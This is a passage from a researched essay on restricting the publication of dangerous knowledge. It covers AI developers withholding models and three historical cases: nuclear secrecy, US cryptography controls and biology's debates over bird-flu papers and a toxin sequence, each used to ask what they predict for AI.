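Microsoft followed with a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 model. OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test text, which made a direct comparison possible. Anthropic had not published comparable figures when thezvi wrote. He suggested that American securities law might have prevented the company from doing so, because it had just sold shares to the public and was in a "quiet period" until 14 December.

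### Evidence that could settle the motive

When OpenAI returned to open weights in 2025, it trained new models instead of publishing GPT-3, which was then five years old. Safety and the protection of sales are both poor explanations, since anyone could already download stronger models. It is more plausible that OpenAI feared lawsuits over the training data, or that few people would have wanted the model. If developers keep publishing new models while withholding harmless old ones, then neither safety nor sales fully explains why they withhold models.

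For restricted models, the missing evidence is mostly about what the restrictions cost developers. Limiting Mythos Preview cost Anthropic revenue if the company had plenty of spare computing power at the time, but very little if it had none. Records of its available computing power and the customers it refused would show which was true. The dates on which Google DeepMind researchers submitted papers for approval would show whether the company delays dangerous findings or mainly useful ones.

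Company filings may eventually supply some of this evidence, because a listed company must tell investors about serious risks to its revenue. Filings can also show how far a public statement binds the company. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to "pace the frontier". According to thezvi, Anthropic told investors in a filing before it sold its shares that his call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

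## How nuclear physics went from voluntary silence to state secrecy

Aschenbrenner modelled his forecast of a government AGI project on the Manhattan Project. But nuclear secrecy began before that project, when a few physicists tried to persuade their colleagues to stop publishing. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study that considers classifying AI research on the nuclear model, quotes the physicist Enrico Fermi's later remark that physicists had started the secrecy, rather than generals or security officers. Fermi held the physicist Leo Szilard mostly responsible.

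### Szilard's campaign of 1939

Szilard, a Hungarian who left Germany when Hitler took power, had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. In a chain reaction, a particle triggers a change in one atom, which releases particles that trigger the same change in others. In 1934, before he knew of a reaction that would work, Szilard applied for a British patent on the idea and asked the government to keep it secret. The patent remained unpublished until 1949, according to historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, The Nuclear Secrecy Blog. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein told Katja Grace that people at the time saw Szilard as a kind of crank, perhaps accurately.

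In January 1939 news reached New York, where Szilard now lived, that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. This process, called fission, could support a chain reaction if each split released more than one new neutron on average. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a team of nuclear physicists in Paris. Szilard warned of bombs "in the hands of certain governments" and said that physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publishing. He promised to cable if they reached a decision.

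The French did not reply. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructed the events from the physicists' papers and from interviews. Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission research and didn't mention secrecy, so the French had good reason to think that Fermi would publish first if they waited.

By mid-March Fermi, Szilard and others at Columbia University had found that fission released about two neutrons. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the papers. Then Joliot-Curie's team reported in *Nature* that fission released neutrons, and Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons were released.

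On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a detailed plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists promised their support, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold its results. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted that secrecy would work.

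Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open exchange between scientists and thought bombs were many years away. If others published first, his team might lose the credit for its discoveries and therefore the money to develop nuclear power. A mistaken American press release had also led him to believe that the main result was already public. In a letter of 19 April, he told Szilard that he agreed with the principle, but that an agreement would work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question.

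This objection was fair, because a physicist who kept quiet while others published would lose the credit and make nobody safer. But it was also partly self-fulfilling, since by Weart's account the plan mainly lacked French agreement. Weart thought the French might have taken the proposal more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them. As far as they knew, the proposal came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group.

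On 22 April, *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study of Szilard that Grace wrote for the institute, concludes that the publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. That may overstate the effect of one paper. The Columbia physicists had measured the neutrons independently, and newspapers were already discussing chain reactions, so withholding the French estimate would probably have delayed those programmes rather than prevented them.

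### A committee of physicists

When war began in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Those in the neutral United States mostly kept publishing. Szilard asked the government's new uranium committee to organise secrecy, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications they needed to build their reputations. In April 1940 an admiral at one of the committee's meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

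Szilard had already withheld his own paper on nuclear reactors, and he persuaded several colleagues to hold back theirs. One was Louis Turner of Princeton, who had predicted that reactors could produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, in Berkeley, announcing that they had produced neptunium, an essential step towards plutonium. McMillan and Abelson had not connected their work with the fission problem.

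Their letter exposed a weakness in letting each author decide whether to publish, since authors may not recognise that a finding is dangerous. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a more organised system. Breit chaired a subcommittee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, and asked journal editors to send the subcommittee papers on fission before publication. Its members commented by post, cleared harmless papers for publication and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

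Within a few weeks Breit's committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any government involvement. Unlike Szilard, Breit had the backing of a respected institution and needed agreement only within one country, where nearly all important physics papers passed through a single journal. The war had also changed people's minds, because German troops were defeating France as he wrote his letters. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier, but that the country was now in many respects "essentially on a war basis". The physicists accepted censorship once war seemed close, a year and a half before the United States entered it.

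### The graphite measurements

The nuclear reactor Fermi wanted to build needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons. The main candidates were heavy water, which was extremely scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed encouragingly few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret. But George Pegram, a senior colleague, later made the same request, and Fermi did not publish.

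In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured a much higher figure. The German programme gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, of which it never had enough. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) gives good reasons to doubt this. It draws on wartime reports from both countries and redoes Bothe's calculation with modern data. American and German physicists had relied on the same inaccurate value for another property of carbon, and Fermi almost certainly got his low figure by mistake. The two programmes differed more in their materials. German graphite was less pure than any that Fermi's team considered. The Americans found an unusually pure raw material in Pennsylvania, and their government then gave them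 first claim on a large manufacturer's output. Germany had no such source, and its steel industry was already short of coke, from which graphite is made.

By February 1942 the German army knew that Bothe's graphite had been impure, but judged it practically impossible to make purer graphite. If Fermi had published, German physicists might have looked harder for better graphite, but they would still have lacked the materials. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog notes that the Germans knew of the main possibilities at the same time as the Americans, but judged the effort harder and riskier. MIRI's summary, written before the graphite research, similarly concludes that Szilard's efforts as a whole probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may have mattered little because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

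### What the silence told Flerov

In 1940 Georgy Flerov and another Soviet physicist reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium sometimes splits without an outside neutron. According to a Soviet account relayed by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books, the lack of an American response to this important paper was a sign of a bomb project. In 1942 Flerov, by then a Red Army officer, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and urged Stalin in a letter to start a Soviet project. The authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence confirmed the Western work, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

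Flerov needed little secret information to make his inference. During the war, even TIME reported that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so little new research was not secret.

Other Soviet scientists had seen the possibilities before Flerov wrote his letter, so popular accounts can make too much of it. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, had already proposed military work on atomic energy, citing Soviet research and recent papers, most of them foreign. American censorship came too late to hide the basic idea from the Soviet Union, but an attentive reader could infer from it that Americans were taking the idea seriously.

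### From the journals to the army

Wellerstein told Grace that control passed gradually from scientists to the military between 1939 and 1943. The table follows his account and adds the postwar law.

| Period | Who controlled publication | How the control worked | What part war played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1939 | Individual physicists | They asked colleagues to wait | Fear of war won wide support, but not France's |
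| From June 1940 | American physicists and journal editors | Breit's committee reviewed papers | German victories persuaded doubters |
| 1940 to 1942 | Civilian research agencies | The government paid for the work and set conditions | The country prepared for war, then entered it |
| From 1942 | The army | Officers guarded sites, vetted staff and limited what each person knew | The army wanted the bomb for the war |
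| From 1946 | A civilian commission | Congress made unauthorised disclosure a crime | Congress acted in peacetime, as relations with the Soviet Union worsened |

The physicists had made the change to state secrecy easier by accepting that somebody should approve their papers. Funding then gave the government much more control over them. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, five times the estimate of Vannevar Bush, who had organised the government's wartime research. No university could pay for work on that scale, so physicists who wanted to take part had to accept the army's rules. *How nuclear information has been hidden* (Harris, 2021), a review of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, notes that many physicists at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, thought the secrecy was contrary to scientific ideals.

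Wellerstein told Grace that the scientists who set up the early secrecy controls thought they would be temporary, and that even military planners expected to lift most of them shortly after the war.

### The Smyth Report and information "born secret"

In August 1945, days after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the army published an official account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth Report explained the basic science and how the government had organised the work, but left out the design of the bombs. The report also helped the army keep secrets, because scientists from the project now knew which subjects they could discuss.

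Bush doubted that the government could keep the science itself secret. In September 1945 he told President Truman that the secret lay mainly in construction details and manufacturing. He argued that the United States could not keep scientific findings from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists. He favoured exchanging scientific knowledge and working towards international control of atomic weapons. That idea was common even among military men until relations with the Soviet Union worsened.

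Breit's promise of eventual publication proved harder to keep than it had seemed in 1940. Bernstein's *Secrets* recounts that letters from the discoverers of plutonium to the *Physical Review* stayed unpublished until after the war. When the journal's editor, John Tate, wanted to print the delayed plutonium papers, their authors were in favour. The physicist Edward Condon agreed that more delay would harm research, but the atmosphere was "so charged with spy scare hysteria" that he wanted to check every possible way first, according to APS News (2024). Tate therefore wrote to the former chairman of the Manhattan Project's declassification committee. Physicists had set up the system for delaying publication themselves, but Tate now felt he needed an official's reassurance before printing the papers.

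The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made state control permanent. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave the government a monopoly on the key nuclear materials. It also established "restricted data", a legal category for information about atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material and its use for power.

Information usually becomes secret only when officials decide to classify it. Restricted data, later called "born secret", was secret from its creation unless the Commission released it. The rule applied to everyone, so even a private researcher with no government funding could discover something she had no right to publish. The Federation of American Scientists calls the government's power to classify privately produced nuclear information constitutionally questionable, and says it last did so in 2001.

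The war left the government with much to keep secret, but it does not explain why the government kept the controls in peacetime. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) describes restricted data as a category that the United States created to protect its emerging nuclear monopoly. Congress might have relaxed the rules if international control had succeeded, but rivalry with the Soviet Union gave it a reason to keep them.

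### Atoms for Peace and the *Progressive* case

Strict secrecy made it hard to build a civilian nuclear industry or to offer reactors to allies. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed international cooperation on civilian uses of nuclear energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed companies to own and run reactors under a government licence, and let some of them see restricted data. The Commission also declassified a large amount of reactor research. In 1955 scientists from both sides of the Cold War presented their work at a United Nations conference in Geneva. Joliot-Curie had written to Szilard that March that the conference would not address all the problems nuclear energy posed for humanity.

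Officials decided how far the field reopened. Companies could learn how to run a power station, but information about weapons was still "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it was created.

In 1979 the government tried to apply the rule to a magazine, *The Progressive*, which planned to publish an article by Howard Morland about the hydrogen bomb. Morland had no security clearance and no access to restricted data, but the government obtained a court order blocking publication. It dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine then published the article.

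Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, another review of Wellerstein's book, raises the question of whether the government leaked the secret itself by trying to suppress Morland's drawings. The attempt probably made the drawings more informative, because officials were unlikely to go to court over a harmless mistake. The government then dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the born-secret rule was compatible with freedom of speech.

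### What secrecy achieved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had thought the Soviets might need as long as 20 years. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos, had given the Soviet Union details of the American design, which Soviet scientists followed closely in their first bomb. Merkulov (1944), in *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria*, reported that Soviet state security was still seeking more detail on uranium work abroad.

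The American system was therefore much better at silencing editors and loyal physicists than at stopping spies. Bush had warned Truman in writing that if both countries worked in secret and Russia spied, Russia would probably benefit considerably from American science, while Americans would gain little from Russia's.

But Soviet scientists also did a great deal of the work themselves. They had studied fission before the Manhattan Project began, they had to check what the spies sent, and in 1951 they tested a bomb of their own design. Historians often estimate that espionage saved them a year or two. If that is right, perfect American secrecy would have delayed the Soviet bomb, though not by decades.

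Materials and industry were harder obstacles to overcome. The Soviet project began with too little uranium and took supplies from defeated Germany. Groves made no appreciable effort to learn about Japan's atomic work because he thought Japan had too little uranium, industry and skilled staff to build a bomb. Isegoria's *120 kilograms of heavy water were being delivered to the Nazis* (2025) reproduces his explanation. Britain had plenty of knowledge, since its scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project until the 1946 Act ended most of the cooperation, but it did not test a bomb until 1952.

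Mark and Scher observe that nine states have nuclear weapons and that there is no widely publicised case of any other group acquiring one. They suggest that secrecy may have helped indirectly. Control of nuclear material explains the same facts at least as well, because a group that had read the Smyth Report and Morland's article would still have lacked the material to build a weapon. The two effects can't be cleanly separated in the American record, since the 1946 Act put both the information and the material under government control.

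## How government control of cryptography was relaxed

After the Second World War, the American government had a near-monopoly on serious cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, but by 2000 it had given up most of its control. Cryptography needs only mathematics and a computer, so a state can control it only by controlling what people publish and sell. To stop others from building a nuclear bomb, a state can guard the uranium as well as the physics.

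### Two discoveries of the same idea

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, took over this monopoly from the army and navy. People who invented code machines for the government could not sell or discuss them. William Friedman, the army's leading cryptologist, made nine inventions between 1933 and 1944. Four of his patent applications were still secret in 1980, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

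Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. An army could send keys by courier, but a bank or shop that dealt with strangers could not. If 1,000 people want to write to one another in private, they need 499,500 shared keys, one for every pair of people. With public-key cryptography, they need only one key pair each. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. This lets a customer safely send a card number to a shop she has never dealt with.

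The best-known method, RSA, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Suppose a recipient chooses the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with the number 3. To send the message "4", someone computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. To recover the message, the recipient uses a private number, 7, to compute 31⁷, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. An eavesdropper could work out the 7 by splitting 33 into 3 and 11, but nobody knows how to split the product quickly on an ordinary computer when each prime has hundreds of digits.

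British intelligence had the idea first. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British equivalent of the NSA, wrote two papers in 1970 on the possibility of encryption without a shared secret key. According to The Aperiodical, his colleague Clifford Cocks then found essentially the RSA method four years before anyone announced it publicly. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a related way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. GCHQ kept all of this secret until December 1997.

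GCHQ kept its discovery secret for more than two decades, but outsiders made the same discovery within a few years. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, and in 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced RSA, named after their initials. They did not know about the British work. Diffie later accepted GCHQ's claim to a parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

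### Standards and research money

Banks wanted encryption before universities had much to offer them. In 1971 Lloyds Bank asked IBM to protect the messages sent by its cash dispensers, according to *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, an official NSA history (Johnson, 1998). IBM's work led to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data.

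The NSA helped IBM design DES and used its position to weaken the cipher. The agency wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides settled on 56, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who drew on declassified documents. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so removing eight bits made it 256 times quicker to try every key. In 1979 the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, publicly called the charge that his agency had tampered with DES "totally false", which the documents show was at best misleading.

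The NSA also tried to influence which research the government paid for. In April 1977 two of its officials told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds civilian research, that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all work on cryptography. NSF lawyers had already looked for such a rule and found none. The NSF agreed to let the NSA comment on applications, but it would not accept advice to reject a project unless the NSA gave reasons.

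By then the NSA had already missed its best chance, when it reviewed and approved the NSF grant that Rivest used to develop RSA. An NSA historian later complained that the proposal was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

### A warning letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that published Hellman's work and was about to hold a conference on it. He warned that publishing papers on cryptography could break arms export regulations. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists found that he worked for the NSA.

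Stanford's lawyer advised Hellman that he could legally publish. The university would defend him if he were prosecuted, but he would have to serve any jail sentence himself. Two of Hellman's students had planned to present papers at the conference, at Cornell University that October. Hellman, who had tenure, read the papers for them while they stood on stage. The government took no action.

Inman denied that the NSA had tried to suppress the research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. But Johnson records that Meyer had been pushing the same idea inside the agency, where it was one of several options for stopping publication.

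The legal basis for the threat was weak. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that the arms regulations were unconstitutional where they imposed a *prior restraint* (a ban on speech before it is published) on private researchers' cryptographic ideas. They added that review before publication might be lawful if it had precise rules and proper safeguards. Inman disagreed, and the opinion did not bind the NSA. It stayed unpublished for almost two years, until a congressional hearing in 1980.

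The government had firmer legal powers over patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must keep an invention secret if a defence agency considers disclosure harmful. In 1978 it issued a secrecy order against George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, who had applied to patent an encryption device. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed how the device worked.

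The other order covered a voice scrambler for telephones and CB radios that Carl Nicolai and his partners had invented and hoped to sell for about $100. TIME reported that the NSA had first offered the inventors research contracts and then consulting work, and that they had turned down both. NSA staff disagreed about the device. According to an NSA article that a reader quotes on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), two departments saw no reason for secrecy, and one official said the technique was already too widely known. Inman chose to "err on the side of national security".

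Davida and Nicolai protested, newspapers took up their cases, and the government lifted both orders before the end of 1978. Friedman had little choice but to accept secrecy because he was a government employee, but the agency had no such power over a professor or a small business.

### Inman's campaign and voluntary review

Inman's lawyers then drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years. Anyone who disobeyed could go to prison. Congress and the Carter administration were moving towards fewer military controls on trade, and the bill made no progress.

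He had more success by talking to researchers. In January 1979 he gave the first public speech by an NSA director, arguing that uncontrolled publication endangered the country but also calling for a dialogue with universities. A group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer then worked out a compromise.

*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes a review system proposed in 1981. Authors could send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain any changes it wanted as far as it could. Authors who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee. The NSA's director would choose two members and the president's science adviser would choose three. Authors would not have to submit their papers to the agency or follow its advice.

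Hellman voted for the plan. Davida was the only member to vote against it, because he feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases with the authors. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. Reviewing was unusually easy because the field had only a few dozen researchers and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. The system lasted about a decade, and Inman said it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

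The low number of objections is weak evidence that the system protected secrets, because authors who expected objections could choose not to submit their papers. Authors had less choice under Breit's review of fission papers in 1940, because journal editors submitted the papers.

### The Corson report and NSDD-189

Cryptography was one of several fields in which officials wanted to restrict research during the Cold War. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, reported that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, but very little of it through universities and open science. The panel warned that "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm security, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

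President Reagan accepted much of this argument in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which he signed in September 1985. It states that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as opposed to industrial development or research that a company keeps to itself. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the government should classify it. The government should not restrict such research if it is unclassified, unless a statute says so.

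The directive made informal pressure on researchers harder to justify, but it had two large gaps. Its exception for statutes meant that export-control law could still apply, and it protected only research results, whereas the next dispute was about software that people could use.

### Encryption as a weapon

The government classed encryption as a munition, so companies needed a government licence to export it. At first this cost American industry little. Licensed exports of cryptographic devices came to only $1.8 million in fiscal year 1979, according to the House committee. But by the 1990s, software companies wanted to build encryption into products they sold worldwide, and the government readily approved only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys.

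In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Others soon copied it abroad over the internet. In 1993 federal investigators began examining whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition. During the investigation, MIT's university press published the program's code as a book. The regulations did not restrict books, so anyone abroad could buy a copy, scan the pages and rebuild the program. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

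The government also tried to influence which encryption Americans used within the United States. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would strongly encrypt telephone calls while two government agencies each held half of a key that could decrypt them. Investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen in. The ACM (1994), a society of computer scientists, reported that the White House presented this as "a voluntary program".

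Few people outside the government bought Clipper phones. Foreign customers had an obvious reason to avoid a product whose keys were held by American officials. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could get the encryption while bypassing investigators' access. The government could have made the scheme compulsory, but that would have meant a much harder fight in Congress and the courts.

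### Bernstein and Junger

Two academics challenged the export rules under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post such programs online for a course. Both argued that source code is a way of expressing ideas.

| Date | Court | Decision | Status |
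|---|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | Federal trial court in California (Bernstein) | The arms rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on encryption source code | A trial court's ruling, which does not bind other courts |
| July 1998 | Federal trial court in Ohio (Junger) | The export rules did not violate the First Amendment | Reversed on appeal in April 2000 |
| 6 May 1999 | Three judges of the Ninth Circuit appeals court (Bernstein) | The export controls violated the First Amendment as applied to encryption source code | Withdrawn on 30 September 1999, so not a precedent |
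| 4 April 2000 | Sixth Circuit appeals court (Junger) | The First Amendment protects source code | A precedent in that circuit, but it did not strike down the export rules |

Bernstein's victory of May 1999 is not settled law, though people often cite it that way. The three judges were divided. They also held that the controls on source code could not be separated from those on other encryption products, as the Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999) explains, so the ruling threatened the whole system. The government asked for a rehearing, and Chief Judge Hug's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) granted one before a larger group of judges and withdrew the earlier opinion. The larger group never decided the question, because the government relaxed its rules first. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2003, when Bernstein no longer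 faced a concrete threat of prosecution.

The ruling in Junger's case still stands, but the judges accepted that national security could sometimes justify restrictions on code, and they sent the case back to the trial court to consider the new rules. Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is also unclear whether AI model weights count as speech.

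### Why the government gave way

The government relaxed its rules in stages. In late 1996 it moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use technology, and in 1998 it allowed wider export of products with 56-bit keys. In September 1999 it announced that companies could sell retail products with keys of any length to almost every country after a single technical review. Those rules, which took effect in January 2000, also let people post freely available source code online if they notified the government.

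The court cases probably affected when the controls were relaxed and how source code was treated. The May 1999 ruling was still in force when the government announced the last change. But the first two changes came before any appeals court had ruled. If the government had feared only the courts, it could have tried to keep its other controls by exempting only source code.

Foreign competition was a better reason to relax controls on finished products. Johnson cites a March 1994 study that counted 1,952 encryption products developed and distributed in 33 countries. The count doesn't measure how good they were or how many people used them, and Inman later recalled that there had been "no demand" for encryption outside governments. Foreign supply alone can't explain the change in controls, since the products were on sale for years before the government relaxed them.

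Growing commercial demand was probably the most important reason controls were relaxed in the 1990s. Once people shopped and banked online, companies needed strong encryption in ordinary software, and each restriction cost American firms sales that foreign rivals could take. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* reported that a National Research Council panel called for looser export controls in 1996. Commercial demand would have mattered less if foreign customers had been unable to buy strong encryption elsewhere.

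The government's earlier retreat over research papers came in the late 1970s, when the NSA failed to get the law it wanted or to enforce its secrecy orders. The market for encryption was then too small for commerce to explain the retreat. Hellman credited public debate, because newspapers sympathised with academics defending their right to publish. Doubts among the Justice Department's lawyers also made prosecution risky.

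### What control achieved, and what is left of it

Export controls made many products much weaker. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours. A 40-bit key has 65,536 times fewer possible values, so at the same speed the search would have taken about three seconds. An intelligence agency could presumably search faster. The rules also affected Americans, because some companies sold one weak version everywhere rather than maintain two.

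Control may also have delayed the spread of encryption. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreigners adopted the new methods much more slowly than he had expected, and that the damage to intelligence was smaller than he had feared. But he attributed the slow adoption to a lack of demand, so it might have happened without any controls.

Weak encryption also harmed security. Some websites kept supporting the old export-grade keys long after the rules had changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could exploit those keys. Inman eventually came to agree with much of Hellman's view. After thieves stole parts of the designs for the F-35 fighter jet, he said that if he could make the decision again, he would ask how quickly researchers could supply encryption to protect private companies as well as the government.

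The American government still has some of its powers over cryptography. Companies must report certain encryption products or submit them for review, and they cannot freely export them to countries under embargo. Military encryption remains on the munitions list. The NSA can also influence the field through research grants and technical standards, which attract less attention than a threat of prosecution.

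Invention secrecy has also survived. The Federation of American Scientists (2014) counted 5,520 secrecy orders in force that September, and there were 5,915 six years later, according to figures quoted on Schneier on Security. The orders cover every field of technology, and most of those in force in 2014 dated from earlier years. Cryptography may account for very few of them. In 1980 Inman testified that the NSA had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old.

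## Publication limits in biology and what the three histories predict for AI

Biologists publish nearly everything, and since the 1970s they have argued over a small number of exceptions. Funders, advisers and editors judge the difficult cases one at a time, and they have usually decided in favour of publishing. The field has had neither the blanket secrecy that the Atomic Energy Act imposed on weapons physics nor a government retreat like the one over encryption exports.

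### A pause on experiments

In 1973 biologists at a research conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The Academy turned to Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the risks better.

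Berg had advantages that Szilard lacked in 1939. The Academy backed him, and his request was public, so every laboratory could see that its rivals had received it too. He also asked scientists only to delay new experiments, whereas Szilard wanted physicists to risk losing credit for work they had already done. No laboratory is widely known to have broken the moratorium.

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, but that a few experiments should still wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines along these lines in 1976 and relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them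 with a policy that would cover all biohazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research".

Asilomar is a poor precedent for limits on publication, although it is a popular model for AI and AI researchers met there in 2017 to draw up their own principles. Berg's group restricted what scientists did in the laboratory and left them free to report what they found. The agreement was also easy to enforce because many of the laboratories depended on NIH grants, whereas no public funder has that power over a company that pays for its own training runs.

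### Two bird-flu papers

After the anthrax attacks of 2001, biologists worried more about deliberate misuse. In 2003 the editors of leading journals agreed that they would sometimes have to change or reject papers that could do too much harm. The American government then set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which could make recommendations but had no power to censor.

The board faced its hardest case in 2011. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had separately studied how H5N1 bird flu might start to spread between mammals. NIH had helped fund both projects. In December the board unanimously recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the teams' general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work.

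The journals were willing to consider this if researchers and health officials who needed the missing details could still get them. American officials found no practical way to arrange that, partly because of export-control and freedom-of-information laws. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which lasted about a year. In February participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

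At the end of March the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to support publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to support publication of Fouchier's. The board said that the authors had clarified their findings and that it had received new information about the risks and benefits. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter that the meeting had been biased towards finding a way out of a difficult situation. He may have been right, since a third of the voters still opposed Fouchier's paper after hearing the case for it.

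The Dutch government had a stronger legal claim than the American board. It said that sending the paper to an American journal was an export of dual-use technology, so Fouchier needed a government licence. He applied under protest and received one in April 2012, and both papers came out that year. European rules exempt basic scientific research, but in 2013 a Dutch court agreed with the government that the exemption did not cover this paper. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether such papers need a licence.

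The dispute shows how hard it is to withhold a result once the research is finished. Fouchier had described his findings at a conference months before the board acted, and copies of the manuscripts were already circulating. AI developers can avoid the problem the American officials could not solve by giving approved users access through an API.

### A toxin sequence withheld and released

In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers by Californian public-health researchers who had found what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin. They left out the genetic sequence because there was no known treatment for the toxin. Government scientists later showed that an existing antitoxin neutralized it, which removed the main reason for secrecy, and the sequence became public.

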